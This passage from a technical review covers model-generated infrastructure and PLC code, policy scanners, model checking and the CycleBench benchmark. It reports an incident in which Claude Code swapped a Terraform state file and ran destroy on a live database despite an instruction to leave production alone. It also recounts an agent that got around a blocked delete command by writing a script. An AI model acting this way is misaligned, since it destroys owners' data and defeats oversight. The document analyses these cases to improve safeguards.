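GenSIaC takes a different approach, teaching a model to warn about flaws through examples instead of rewards. Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GENSIAC*, collected 11,000 flawed scripts for Ansible, Chef and Puppet, tools that configure existing servers. The static analyser GLITCH had found at least one of nine kinds of weakness in each script. The researchers turned each script into two examples, one that asks the model to write the script from a description and one that asks it to inspect the finished script. In both, the correct answer has a comment above the flawed line:

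```yaml
# Security smell! Hard-coded secret...
password: "@ns1b13"
```

The password stays in the file. Li and colleagues argue that many such weaknesses can't be fixed without information from the user. A warning is better than silence, and a scanner-based reward wouldn't encourage the model to write one. But the training examples contain the flaws as well as the comments, so a model could learn to write a bad password and label it correctly.

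The main results measure how accurate the labels are, so they don't show that the trained model wrote fewer flaws. They use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. CodeLlama-13B's score rose from 0.276 to 0.771 when writing scripts and from 0.303 to 0.858 when inspecting them. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.549 for writing and 0.592 for inspecting.

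GLITCH's labels also include false alarms. For the test set, Li and colleagues picked 270 scripts that GLITCH had flagged and removed the false alarms by hand, which left only 148. They used GLITCH's labels directly for the training examples, so the model probably learned some false alarms along with the real flaws.

Training on one task barely helped with the other. When trained only on the inspection examples, CodeLlama scored 0.850 at inspecting scripts but 0.244 at labelling flaws in scripts it wrote itself, slightly below its score before training. When it was trained only on the writing examples, its inspection score fell to 0.138. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to find flaws in other people's configurations will find them in its own.

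## What policy scanners and plans cannot see

TerraFormer's reward came from Terraform's plan and from policy checks on the plan. Many companies rely on the same checks before they deploy. But a plan is only a forecast, and HashiCorp calls its planned values "an estimation" of the state after deployment. The plan can omit some dangers and show others as ordinary changes.

### Values that don't exist yet

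When Terraform creates a network or a server, the cloud provider assigns its ID and address. Until then, the plan shows "(known after apply)" in their place. Cloud Posse explains that Terraform can't practically work out every detail in advance, so people can still approve a plan with these values missing.

The following setting lists the networks that may reach a service on Microsoft's cloud. Terraform hasn't created the first network yet, and the second is written as fixed text.

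```hcl
virtual_network_subnet_ids = [azurerm_subnet.example.id, ".../subnets/partner"]
```

A forum post by ddetering, *Sentinel checks of mixed values (references and constants)*, shows what the plan contains for a setting like this:

```
"after_unknown": { "network_acls": [ { "virtual_network_subnet_ids": true } ] }
```

Here `true` means only that the value is unknown. The fixed text is also missing, so a policy can't check whether the partner's network should have access. HashiCorp's *Constant values not appearing in Sentinel Mocks* describes a similar omission as known behaviour. When an expression refers to another object, Terraform's plan data can list the reference and leave out the constants.

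The policy's author has to decide how to treat a missing value. In Rego, a rule that forbids certain networks doesn't match a missing value, so the deployment passes. A rule that requires an approved network blocks the deployment, even if it is safe. Checking again after `apply` helps only a little, because the resource already exists by then and, according to HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks*, the newer policies that can run at that stage only report violations.

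A plan can also succeed when the cloud provider will refuse the request. One example is exceeding Amazon's limits on the size of access policies (johnoct, 2026). The checking tool tflint reads only the source code, so it can't measure a policy that Terraform assembles from several pieces. A Rego rule could sometimes do so, but johnoct says nobody writes one until after an outage.

### Resources that Terraform has no record of

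Terraform creates whatever is in the configuration but not in its state file, and destroys whatever is in the state file but not in the configuration, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. If the state file is missing, a running system looks like an empty account:

```
Plan: 100 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

This plan would be correct for a first deployment. If each resource is properly configured, the plan passes the policy check, and the only clue to the problem is the number 100. The state file is easily lost if it exists on only one computer, and Barrak and colleagues list state kept on a local disk among the configuration problems that can persist long after a change.

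Terraform also has no record of resources that people create by hand. If someone makes a storage bucket in Amazon's web console and leaves it public, the bucket won't appear in any plan.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose an employee called Dana has two access policies, each with one permission:

```hcl
actions = ["ec2:RunInstances"]    # first policy
actions = ["iam:PassRole"]        # second policy
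```

The first policy lets Dana start servers, and the second lets her give a server a role, which is a set of permissions. If the account has an administrator role that servers may use, she can start a server with that role and have it run any command she likes. She is then effectively an administrator, although neither policy grants that directly.

A scanner can check a single policy for this pair of permissions. When they are in separate policies, a rule has to establish that both apply to Dana, and the administrator role may belong to another team's configuration. Rego can express such connections, but the rule's author has to match the resources by hand. HashiCorp warns that results in Sentinel, its own policy language, can be unpredictable when the value linking two resources is unknown.

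### Valid changes that delete data

Some settings can't change on an existing resource, so Terraform destroys the resource and creates a new one. Turning on encryption for an Amazon database is an example:

```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
```

The new database is encrypted and empty. A scanner that reads only the configuration would record an improvement, because the warning about encryption has gone. The plan does show the replacement, but somebody has to notice it and know that the data matter. A Rego rule can look for it:

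```rego
deletes_database if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
}
```

Terraform has a similar safeguard, which rejects any plan that would destroy a resource marked `prevent_destroy`. However, HashiCorp warns that this works only while the resource stays in the configuration. If an agent deletes the whole block that defines a database, the setting is deleted too, and the next `apply` destroys the database.

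### The deletion of a course platform's database

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran Terraform commands that deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, an education site. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the course platform's Terraform project, although Claude advised keeping the two separate. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so the plan listed many resources to create. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the plan listed a hundred when he expected five or six. He was letting Claude run commands without asking permission, so `apply` had already started. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

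Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources individually, and he agreed. Because the state file now described the course platform, Terraform deleted its database, network and load balancers.

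Grigorev had approved the removal of some duplicates, but the command covered everything in the state file. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, and that list would have included the live database. According to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, and neither account mentions him reading a list.

The automated backups disappeared with the database. Two defaults in Terraform's Amazon plug-in make this more likely, according to OpenFabr's copy of its documentation. Deletion protection is off, and deleting a database also deletes its automated backups. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that databases created in its web console do have deletion protection by default. A GitLab engineer asked for the backup setting to be turned off in the company's own tools, in case Terraform deleted a database by mistake (GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups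 on RDS instances*).

Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy of the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. AWS says only that such a recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. Deletion protection would have saved the database, and a scanner with a rule requiring it could have flagged that it was missing long before the deletion. But no scan of the configuration could have revealed that somebody had swapped the state file.

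Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev takes the blame, and he had removed most of the safeguards. But Claude had replaced the state file and had been told to leave production alone. It had enough information to check what `destroy` would delete.

Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself. He has moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform's control. He doubts that blocking particular commands is enough, and recalls a post about an agent that was barred from using a delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. For serious systems, he recommends giving agents no access to production, although he still keeps everything in one Amazon account because he works alone.

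Destructive commands seem to be rare in tests. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 infrastructure tasks to 18 combinations of agent and model, with three attempts at each task. A model that reviewed the logs flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, including some destructive shortcuts. At most about 4% of the 648 attempts therefore included a flagged command, which is still a lot for a system with live data. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of those on cleanup, the kind of job Grigorev had given Claude. Not every task had all three kinds of check, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable.

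### Testing repairs with a scanner

Chauhan's IaC-Guard-V, the repair study mentioned earlier, dates from September 2026 and counts a repair as successful only if it passes three checks. The file must still be readable as Terraform or Kubernetes code, Checkov must no longer report the targeted rule, and Checkov must not report any rule that the original file didn't already break. These are the shares of 50 Terraform files that each model repaired successfully:

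| Model | One attempt, general request | One attempt, rule and resource named | Up to three attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The models did worse when the prompt named the rule and the resource. Chauhan suggests that they focused on that resource and overlooked others in the file with the same problem. A model passes the test only if the whole file is free of the finding, so it could fix exactly what the prompt named and still fail. Some of the gain from feedback may therefore come from learning what the test required.

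Feedback helped most when a file exposed something to the public. For these files, the success rate across the three models rose from 17% with the general request to 94% with feedback. One rule depended on how several resources were connected, and no model satisfied it.

A repair can pass all three checks and still be harmful. If a model deletes the faulty resource, the finding disappears and no new one replaces it. If the original file already has an open port, a repair that opens a second one breaks no new rule, because the test compares which rules are broken, not how many times. Turning on encryption could also pass, even where it would replace a live database with an empty one. Chauhan measured the size of each edit, which could reveal some of these cases, but edit size didn't affect the result. The test files came from Checkov's test suite, so no live data were at risk.

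### Diminishing returns from feedback

In Chauhan's experiment, Opus repaired 17 files on the first attempt, 28 on the second and only one on the third. An older study, Palavalli and Santolucito's *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (2024), found a similar limit. GPT-4o wrote 165 CloudFormation templates and revised them ten times using error messages from a checking tool. Progress stopped at about the fifth round, partly because some corrections created new errors.

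*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, July 2026) helps explain why some failures persist. The study ran configurations for 186 tasks through the same three kinds of check that TerraFormer's reward uses: `validate`, `plan` and a Rego policy written for each task.

| Model | Alone | With documentation lookup | With lookup and up to three retries |
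|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) | 14.0% | 45.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 70.4% | 84.4% |

Both models were old by then. GPT-5.4 scored 62.4% alone, but Jouini didn't test it with lookup or retries.

GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used up all its attempts on another 16%. Retries reduced its failures at `validate` from 27 to 8 and at `plan` from 19 to 7, but its policy failures rose from 9 to 14. More configurations were now reaching the policy check, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean its code had become worse.

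Jouini then put the text of each policy into the prompt, and 11 of those 14 failures (79%) disappeared. The policies had required names that the request never mentioned, such as "example" for a bucket. The other three failures came from faulty tests. Two policies contradicted themselves, and one looked for a value in the wrong place. So none of the 14 clearly showed that the model couldn't do the task.

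### Whether the model or the organisation is at fault

Jouini's result supports the view that the organisation is to blame, because neither a model nor a newly hired engineer could guess an arbitrary name. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually supply a request written by an expert. The paper instead starts from an application's existing code and examines how much of the intended deployment a model can reconstruct.

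Models can also make rules easier to write. In *ARPACCINO*, Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025) gave models five rules in plain English, one of which allowed only virtual machines with four processor cores. Claude Sonnet 4 turned all five into correct Rego without help. GPT-4o got all five right with documentation and checking tools, but none without them. The test was very small. The system still relies on an expert to confirm that each rule means what the organisation intended, and someone has to think of the rule first.

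But the 79% figure comes from only 14 failures, and the missing information was about names, not safety. Lacking that information doesn't excuse a model for leaving a login port open to the whole internet when it could have restricted access.

Stating the rule isn't always enough either. Grigorev says he told Claude to leave production alone, but the platform was deleted anyway because the state file no longer described what he thought it did. A list of the resources about to be deleted, or an agent account without access to them, would have helped more than a clearer policy.

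Training should probably treat the two kinds of rule differently. Naming rules belong in the prompt, because a model penalised for breaking a naming rule it has never seen can only learn to guess the names that the training policies happen to use. A developer could leave basic safety rules out of many prompts but still enforce them in the reward, so that the model learns to follow them without being asked.

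## Compilers, model checkers and expert ratings as feedback for controller code

A compiler can check Structured Text about as quickly as a policy scanner checks Terraform. Haag, Fuchs and colleagues at Siemens used a compiler and a second language model to train Phi-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters (*Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, 2024).

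### A compiler and a lenient judge

The researchers first trained Phi-3 on about 1,300 example programs. Some 300 came from OSCAT, an open library of controller functions, and the rest were Python exercises that GPT-4 had translated into Structured Text. They then ran nine rounds of direct preference optimisation. In each round, the model wrote 15 programs per request, and the RuSTy compiler checked which ones compiled. GPT-3.5 labelled each program that compiled as good or bad. The researchers then paired every good program with every bad one, counting programs that didn't compile as bad. If none of the 15 compiled, GPT-3.5 labelled them all, so a program that didn't compile might still become a preferred answer.

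The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% to about 70%. GPT-4 judged about 45% of the programs correct, but only about 39% both compiled and were judged correct. GPT-4 therefore judged more than two in five of the compiled programs incorrect.

That check was lenient because the prompt told both judges to tolerate minor mistakes, and a missing sensor condition could easily pass for one. Suppose the lift program that never checks the grip compiles and the judge accepts it, while a version that does check the grip fails to compile because it lacks a semicolon. Training would then favor the dangerous program. Most of the requests came from Python exercises, which involve no machinery, so the judge seldom had an interlock to look for. Haag and colleagues recommended adding unit and functional tests.

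### Checking a press for every possible run

A model checker can find a missing condition that both a compiler and a lenient judge let through. This program controls a press with a safety guard:

```
IF StartButton AND GuardClosed THEN
    ClosePress := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF AtBottom THEN
    ClosePress := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

Like the gripper command in the lift program, `ClosePress` stays true after the operator lets go of the button. `AtBottom` comes from a switch that turns on at the end of the stroke. If an engineer tries to start the press with the guard open, it stays still, as it should.

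The first step is to translate the program into states. Only `ClosePress` carries over from one scan to the next, and one formula gives its new value:

```
next ClosePress = (ClosePress OR (StartButton AND GuardClosed))
                  AND NOT AtBottom
```

`ClosePress` has two possible values and the three inputs have eight combinations, which makes 16 cases. The second step is to state the property that the press never closes while the guard is open. In the notation that many model checkers use, it looks like this:

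```
G (ClosePress -> GuardClosed)
```

`G` means "always" and the arrow means "implies". The checker evaluates the property at the end of each scan. It starts with `ClosePress` false, tries all eight input combinations, and does the same from every new state it reaches. It soon finds this route:

| Scan | StartButton | GuardClosed | AtBottom | ClosePress after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
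| 2 | false | **false** | false | **true** |

This is a counterexample. The operator starts the press and opens the guard during the stroke, and the press keeps closing. The repair changes one line:

```
IF AtBottom OR NOT GuardClosed THEN
```

The checker now finds no violation in any of the 16 cases. Every scan in any run is one of these cases, so the property holds however long the press operates.

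The proof concerns the command and the reading from the guard's switch. A heavy press may keep moving briefly after the command ends. If the guard opens just after the controller has read its inputs, the program can't react until the next scan.

### What four methods verify

Researchers have built several systems that return results from compilers and model checkers to a language model so it can repair its code. In *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), a language model plans a program as a set of states and then writes it. A compiler reports one error at a time, because one mistake can trigger several messages. The model checker nuXmv then uses a formal description that the language model has derived from the plant's specification. In one example, the first draft moved a robot arm as soon as someone pressed a button. The version produced after the checks also required the arm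 to be empty.

A proof about a formal description may not apply to the code. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, criticise LLM4PLC for verifying only the design. Their system uses PLCverif, which translates the Structured Text itself into a form a model checker can read. People wrote the properties to be checked in the system's 23-task benchmark, but a language model writes them when a user supplies none.

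With GPT-4o, Agents4PLC produced "verifiable" code for 14 of the 23 tasks, meaning only that the checking tools could process it. The code passed the checks for ten tasks. Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) cites a formal verification success rate of up to 68.8% across 23 tasks, but that figure applies to the 16 easy ones. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the 14 verifiable tasks as Agents4PLC's validation rate, 60.87%, next to 78.3% for its own system. If the 78.3% counts programs that passed, the comparison understates AutoPLC's lead.

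AutoPLC gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet documentation and example programs, then returns errors from the PLC vendor's own programming software. More than 90% of its programs compiled on each of three task sets, which had 914 tasks in total. The programs did much less well when run, and *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) examines this gap scan by scan. On 71 tasks, both AutoPLC and a general-purpose coding system produced code that compiled. AutoPLC passed every test on 35 of them and the other system on 34. The vendor's compiler helped AutoPLC write code that compiled, but that code worked about as often as the other system's.

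*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, comes from the robot maker KUKA and its parent company, Midea. It has an agent review its code against a checklist, compile it and run it with forced inputs. The checklist includes checks for dangerous outputs during alarms and for commands that must never be on together. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so the agent can't pass a check, change the code and deliver the untested version.

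In one refinery task, a flow controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The agent's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. Forcing a low flow exposed the error, and the agent fixed it. When the researchers added such live runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average match with the reference programs' outputs rose from 43.7 to 54.1 out of 100, while the share of programs that compiled hardly changed. However, the score excluded outputs whose names marked them as alarms or faults, which are among the most important for safety.

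| Method | What it checks while writing | Who states the requirements for the check | Headline figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Compilation and a formal description | Language model, with optional human help | 72% | Programs that compile |
| Agents4PLC | Compilation and the code, through PLCverif | The user or a language model | 68.8% | Easy tasks with code the checker can process |
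| AutoPLC | Compilation in the vendor's software | Nobody | Over 90% | Programs that compile |
| SemaPLC | Checklist, compilation and live runs | Researchers write the checklist, the agent writes the tests | 72.6% | Programs that satisfy at least 80% of their formal properties |

SemaPLC's 72.6% is an average over seven models from 2026, and the agent never saw the properties used to check its programs. This is the most demanding of these figures, but a program needs to satisfy only 80% of the properties to pass. The benchmark has about five per task, so a press program could break the rule about the guard and still pass by satisfying the other four. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, SemaPLC reached 82.1% and AutoPLC 79.5%, a difference of three tasks out of 117, and the researchers did not repeat the runs. Kim and colleagues have since run versions of all four methods in simulated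 plants.

### What engineers' ratings measure

Fakih and colleagues asked a panel of people with varying PLC experience to score programs from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. The three questions covered how accurately the code did its job without errors, how easy it was to understand and change, and how well it followed industry standards, but none was specifically about safety.

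| | Correctness | Maintainability | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4 with LLM4PLC | 7.75 | 6.125 | 6.0 |
| Code Llama 34B alone | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Code Llama 34B with LLM4PLC | 6.5 | 4.75 | 4.0 |

The paper doesn't state the size of the panel, and the averages are consistent with as few as eight ratings per question. Its summary also combines GPT-4's rise from 2.25 to 7.75 with Code Llama's 72% compilation rate.

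The experts preferred GPT-4's code even though Code Llama's compiled more often. Kersting and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they built an assistant for Mitsubishi controllers. They trained a small DeepSeek model on examples that compiled, and it produced valid code for 86% of 100 requests, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1, which had access to the same kind of documentation. Users still preferred GPT-4.1, which explained its programs and structured them well. They noticed that the small model often wrote incoherent logic or left arrays empty, faults that the compiler had missed.

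The AutoPLC study has the most detailed evidence from human raters. Its five raters were three automation engineers, with 8, 7 and 2.5 years of PLC experience, and two doctoral candidates with three years of Structured Text each. They supplied 65 ratings on scales from 1 to 5. The 41 programs that compiled averaged 4.18 for correctness, 4.28 for conformance to industry standards, 4.19 for ease of modification and 4.53 for safety.

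The high safety score is limited evidence that AI-written controller code is safe. Of the 41 programs, 27 came from libraries of general functions, such as searching a string or generating a random number. A rater has little reason to give a string search a low safety score. The raters also read the code without running it on a machine.

Raters scored the 24 programs that failed to compile only on how useful the code was as a reference for their own work. The averages for the three groups of tasks were 4.40, 4.30 and 4.89. The question is sensible for an assistant, because an engineer can fix a wrong function name in a minute and keep the rest. But it measures how much work a draft saves for someone who will correct it. The faulty lift program would make an excellent reference for an engineer who already knows to add the grip sensor. One rater wrote that one of these 24 programs could be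 "deployed as-is", although it had not compiled.

The same raters could spot serious faults. One criticised a motor program that used the state of a button to tell which way the motor was running. The relay acts with a delay, so the motor may not yet have responded to the button. The lift program makes the same kind of mistake. A developer who wanted human ratings for training could ask raters directly whether any step assumes that a machine has moved without checking a sensor.

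According to internal project reports at KUKA and Midea, PLC development time fell by an average of 45%. Like the usefulness scores, this figure does not measure safety.

### Is controller code easier to verify?

There is a good case for formally checking controller code, because a typical PLC program has a fixed set of variables and a model checker can treat each scan as one step. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for PLCs*, by Biallas, Brauer and Kowalewski, presents a checking method designed around the scan cycle. Newer tools also make properties easier to write. *ESBMC-PLC*, a verifier for the graphical PLC language ladder diagram, offers five ready-made property types, including one for mutually exclusive commands.

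The SemaPLC results partly support this view. Tu and colleagues ran PLCverif and nuXmv on 1,293 generated programs. The tools returned a definite result for 76% of the properties of programs with neither timers nor decimal numbers, and for 87% of those with decimal numbers. They returned no definite result for any of the 174 properties of the 32 programs with timers. The faulty lift program has a timer, so this set-up might well have returned no definite result for it either.

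That seems to be a weakness of these particular tools. A checker can, for example, allow a timer to finish on any scan. This covers the real delay along with many others, but it also produces some false alarms.

Not every check needs a model of the plant. Suppose an engineer specifies that the lift must never rise unless `PartGripped` is true. A checker that allows any sensor reading on any scan will cover the case in which the timer has finished and the part is still loose. It will find the fault even if nobody has specified that the gripper sometimes takes 600 milliseconds. But it can't prove that the lift ever rises, because it also allows the case in which the gripper never catches the part. To prove that the lift rises, someone has to describe how the machinery behaves.

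Somebody also has to know which sensors the machine has and what their signals mean. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) point out that current code generators have no lasting knowledge of the particular plant. They propose an assistant that keeps this knowledge and leaves an engineer in control of every step with physical effects.

Vendor dialects cause more trouble than the common standard would suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, wrote valid code for 58% of the tasks from one library in the CODESYS dialect and 15% of the tasks from another library in the Siemens dialect. The second library's functions were longer, so dialect explains only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues also found that MATIEC, the open-source compiler used in LLM4PLC, sometimes rejected correct programs and so gave the model misleading feedback. A model checker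 can also give misleading feedback if it interprets an instruction differently from the controller that will run the program.

The most serious difficulty is stating the right properties. For the SemaPLC study, PLC engineers reviewed the 117 tasks in the Agents4PLC benchmark and found that 53 needed revision. Some properties contradicted each other or contained wrong numbers, and others were true of any program. Researchers had written these small tasks specifically for formal checking, so properties that engineers write under deadline pressure could easily be worse.

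A language model that writes both the program and the property it is checked against can make the same mistake in both. For example, it might assume that the signal from a press's guard is true when the guard is open, when the signal is actually true when the guard is closed. It could then write a program that closes the press only when the guard is open, and a property that this program satisfies.

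Recordings from an existing machine are another way to specify behaviour. In *Trace2ST* (2026), Claude agents wrote programs to recover a controller's Structured Text from recordings of its inputs and outputs. But if nobody opens the guard during a stroke in the recording, it doesn't show what should happen then. If the old program had a flaw, the new one may copy it.

The supporters are largely right that a machine can check a stated property of a small program, but knowing which properties matter still takes an engineer.

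### Verification results as a training reward

The four methods use their checks to guide repairs, not to train the model. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses GRPO with rewards from a formal verification toolchain, but not for controllers. *MetaIndux-PLC* (December 2025) uses a different technique, repeatedly fine-tuning a model with guidance from control logic. No published training run appears to have rewarded a model for controller code that a model checker had proved safe.

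Such a reward would need a different scoring rule from the one the benchmarks use. Suppose a model writes eight press programs, and a checker tests five properties of each. Four programs satisfy all five, while the other four let the press keep closing when the guard opens but satisfy the rest.

| Programs | Properties satisfied | Reward with an 80% threshold | Reward equal to the share satisfied |
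|---|---|---|---|
| 4 that stop when the guard opens | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 that keep closing | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.8 |

All eight programs get the same reward under the threshold, so the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the share instead, GRPO gives the safe programs an advantage of +1 and the dangerous ones −1. A few programs that failed to compile could still pull the group's average below the dangerous programs' reward, as with the public storage buckets. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any program that breaks the rule about the guard.

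Timers would need special care, as timeouts do in symbolic execution. Tu and colleagues count a property as failed when the checker can't reach a verdict, which is a cautious choice for a benchmark. Used as a reward, the same rule would teach a model to avoid timers. The model could count scans instead, since a checker can handle whole numbers, but this is less reliable than a timer because the delay depends on the controller's scan time. Fifty scans take half a second on a controller that scans every 10 milliseconds, but only a quarter of a second on one that scans every 5 milliseconds.

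Leaving undecided properties out of the score would reward code that the checker can't process. A better solution is to improve how the checker handles timers and, until then, to run any program with undecided properties against a simulated clock and machine.

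## Controller programs that are wrong only for a moment: CycleBench

A tester who already has a working program can run the new program beside it and compare their behavior, without writing properties for a model checker. CycleBench, which *Compilation Is Not Correctness* introduced in October 2026, tests model-written Structured Text this way. It gives each program the same inputs as a hidden reference program and compares every declared output after every scan. Many of the faults it found lasted only a few scans and were gone by the end of the test.

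### Four bits in the wrong order

A shift register is a row of stored bits that move along one place at a time. In one CycleBench task, each pulse should copy the input `D0` into `Q0` and move the old values of `Q0`, `Q1` and `Q2` one place along. Separate set and reset inputs override the shift. The reference starts from the far end:

```
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o's program starts from the near end:

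```
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
```

Each assignment takes effect at once, so the next one reads the new value. Suppose the register holds 1111 and `D0` is 0:

| | Reference (Q0–Q3) | GPT-4o's program (Q0–Q3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1111 | 1111 |
| After one assignment | 1111 | 0111 |
| After two | 1111 | 0011 |
| After three | 1111 | 0001 |
| After four | 0111 | 0000 |

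The new 0 runs through all four bits when it should have entered only the first. In the benchmark's test, this happens at scan 12:

| Scan | Event | Reference | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | **0000** |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | **0000** |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles, runs to the end and gives the right final outputs. A tester who checks every fifth scan will catch the fault only if one of those scans is 12 or 13, which is true for two of the five possible starting points.

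### A movement that one scan can start

Two wrong scans may last only 20 milliseconds, which nobody would notice on an indicator lamp, but they could start a motor movement that continues after the error ends. Under PLCopen's *Motion Control Part 1 Version 2.0*, a 2011 specification for controlling motors from PLC programs, a movement starts when the `Execute` input changes from false to true, and changing it back does not stop the movement. The controller maker Beckhoff has the same rule in its manual, *General rules for MC function blocks*.

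Here is a hypothetical program for a robot arm behind a safety guard. `StartMove` feeds the arm's `Execute` input.

```
StartMove := StartButton AND SafeToMove;
SafeToMove := GuardClosed;
```

The lines are in the wrong order, so the first uses the guard reading from the previous scan. Suppose the guard opens in the same scan as somebody presses the button:

| Scan | GuardClosed | StartButton | StartMove, lines swapped | StartMove, as written |
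|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | true | false | false | false |
| 21 | false | true | false | **true** |
| 22 | false | true | false | false |

The output is wrong for only one scan, but the arm then makes its whole movement with the guard open. A well-designed machine would also have a separate safety circuit that cuts the power. The coincidence is rare, but it has many chances to occur on a machine that makes thousands of moves a day.

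CycleBench includes a harmless version of the same mistake. A program for a motion-activated light ran its timer before giving the timer the current sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late.

### How the benchmark compares programs

The researchers gathered 591 candidate programs from GitHub, earlier benchmarks and example collections. They removed those that would not run, reduced near-duplicates, and had two PLC engineers review the remaining tasks, which left 301. Each task has a written requirement, a list of inputs and outputs, a hidden reference program, and at least one scenario, which is a fixed sequence of inputs. Language models helped write the requirements and choose the inputs, but the expected outputs come from running the reference program.

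For each scan, the evaluator gives both programs the same inputs, advances a simulated clock by one scan interval and runs each program once. A program passes only if it keeps the required inputs and outputs and matches the reference exactly after every scan of every scenario.

The benchmark has 684 scenarios and 61,424 scans, but these totals overstate how thorough it is for most tasks. The median task has one scenario of 15 scans, while a single task accounts for 17,606 scans.

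### Compiling and behaving correctly

Eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, wrote the programs in September 2026. They did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Each model answered a plain request and also worked within adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, which kept the compiler feedback but left out the formal checks. Of the 9,632 outcomes, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed.

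The gap was much wider for longer programs. These are the results for plain requests, grouped by the length of the reference:

| Lines in the reference | Tasks | Compiled | Passed | Share of compiled programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 4% |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 9% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 25% |
| Over 80 | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 33% |

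The last column is calculated from the other two rates. The longest group has only 27 tasks, but all eight models did worse on it than on the shortest group.

Better models did not close the gap between compiling and passing. GPT-5.5's programs compiled 96.68% of the time and passed 84.39% of the time, a difference of 12.29 percentage points, compared with 11.63 for GPT-4o. Compiler feedback widened the gap. The compilation rate rose from 84.93% with a plain request to 90.53% with the adapted LLM4PLC, but the pass rate went from 74.63% to 74.42%. A developer who used compilation as the reward would have seen a clear improvement even though the pass rate had not risen.

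### What a tester misses by checking fewer scans

The researchers looked more closely at plain requests to five of the models. Of 1,505 outcomes, 157 were programs that ran to the end with at least one wrong output. The researchers replayed these 157 runs, checking fewer scans each time. Every check except the final-scan check also included the first and last scan of each scenario.

| Scans checked | Failures missed (of 157) | Range across starting points | Apparent pass rate |
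|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | – | 79.53% |
| Every 2nd | 11 (7.01%) | 11–17 | 80.27% |
| Every 5th | 34 (21.66%) | 19–44 | 81.79% |
| Every 10th | 47 (29.94%) | 25–56 | 82.66% |
| Last scan only | 98 (62.42%) | – | 86.05% |

For every fifth scan, the range is 12.10% to 28.03%, so the starting point alone can more than double the number of missed failures.

In 144 of the 157 runs, the faulty program's outputs matched the reference again later in the same scenario. Checking only the last scan was particularly poor at finding outputs updated in the wrong way, as in the shift register, and missed 31 of those 43 failures. Matching outputs at the end don't prove that the program has recovered, since its internal variables may still be wrong.

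### CycleGen: choosing among several drafts

The same researchers built CycleGen to get better programs from existing models without training them. The model first reads the requirement and writes tests with at most six cases and 40 scans in total, predicting the outputs after each scan. In a separate session, where it can't see the tests, it writes five programs. Each program that fails to compile gets one repair attempt. CycleGen then runs the tests on every program that compiles and, without using the hidden reference, picks the one that passes the most cases, breaking ties by the fewest wrong outputs.

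CycleGen raised the pass rate from 74.63% to 83.31%. Most of the gain came from having more drafts:

| Method | Passed | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 74.63% | 1,929 |
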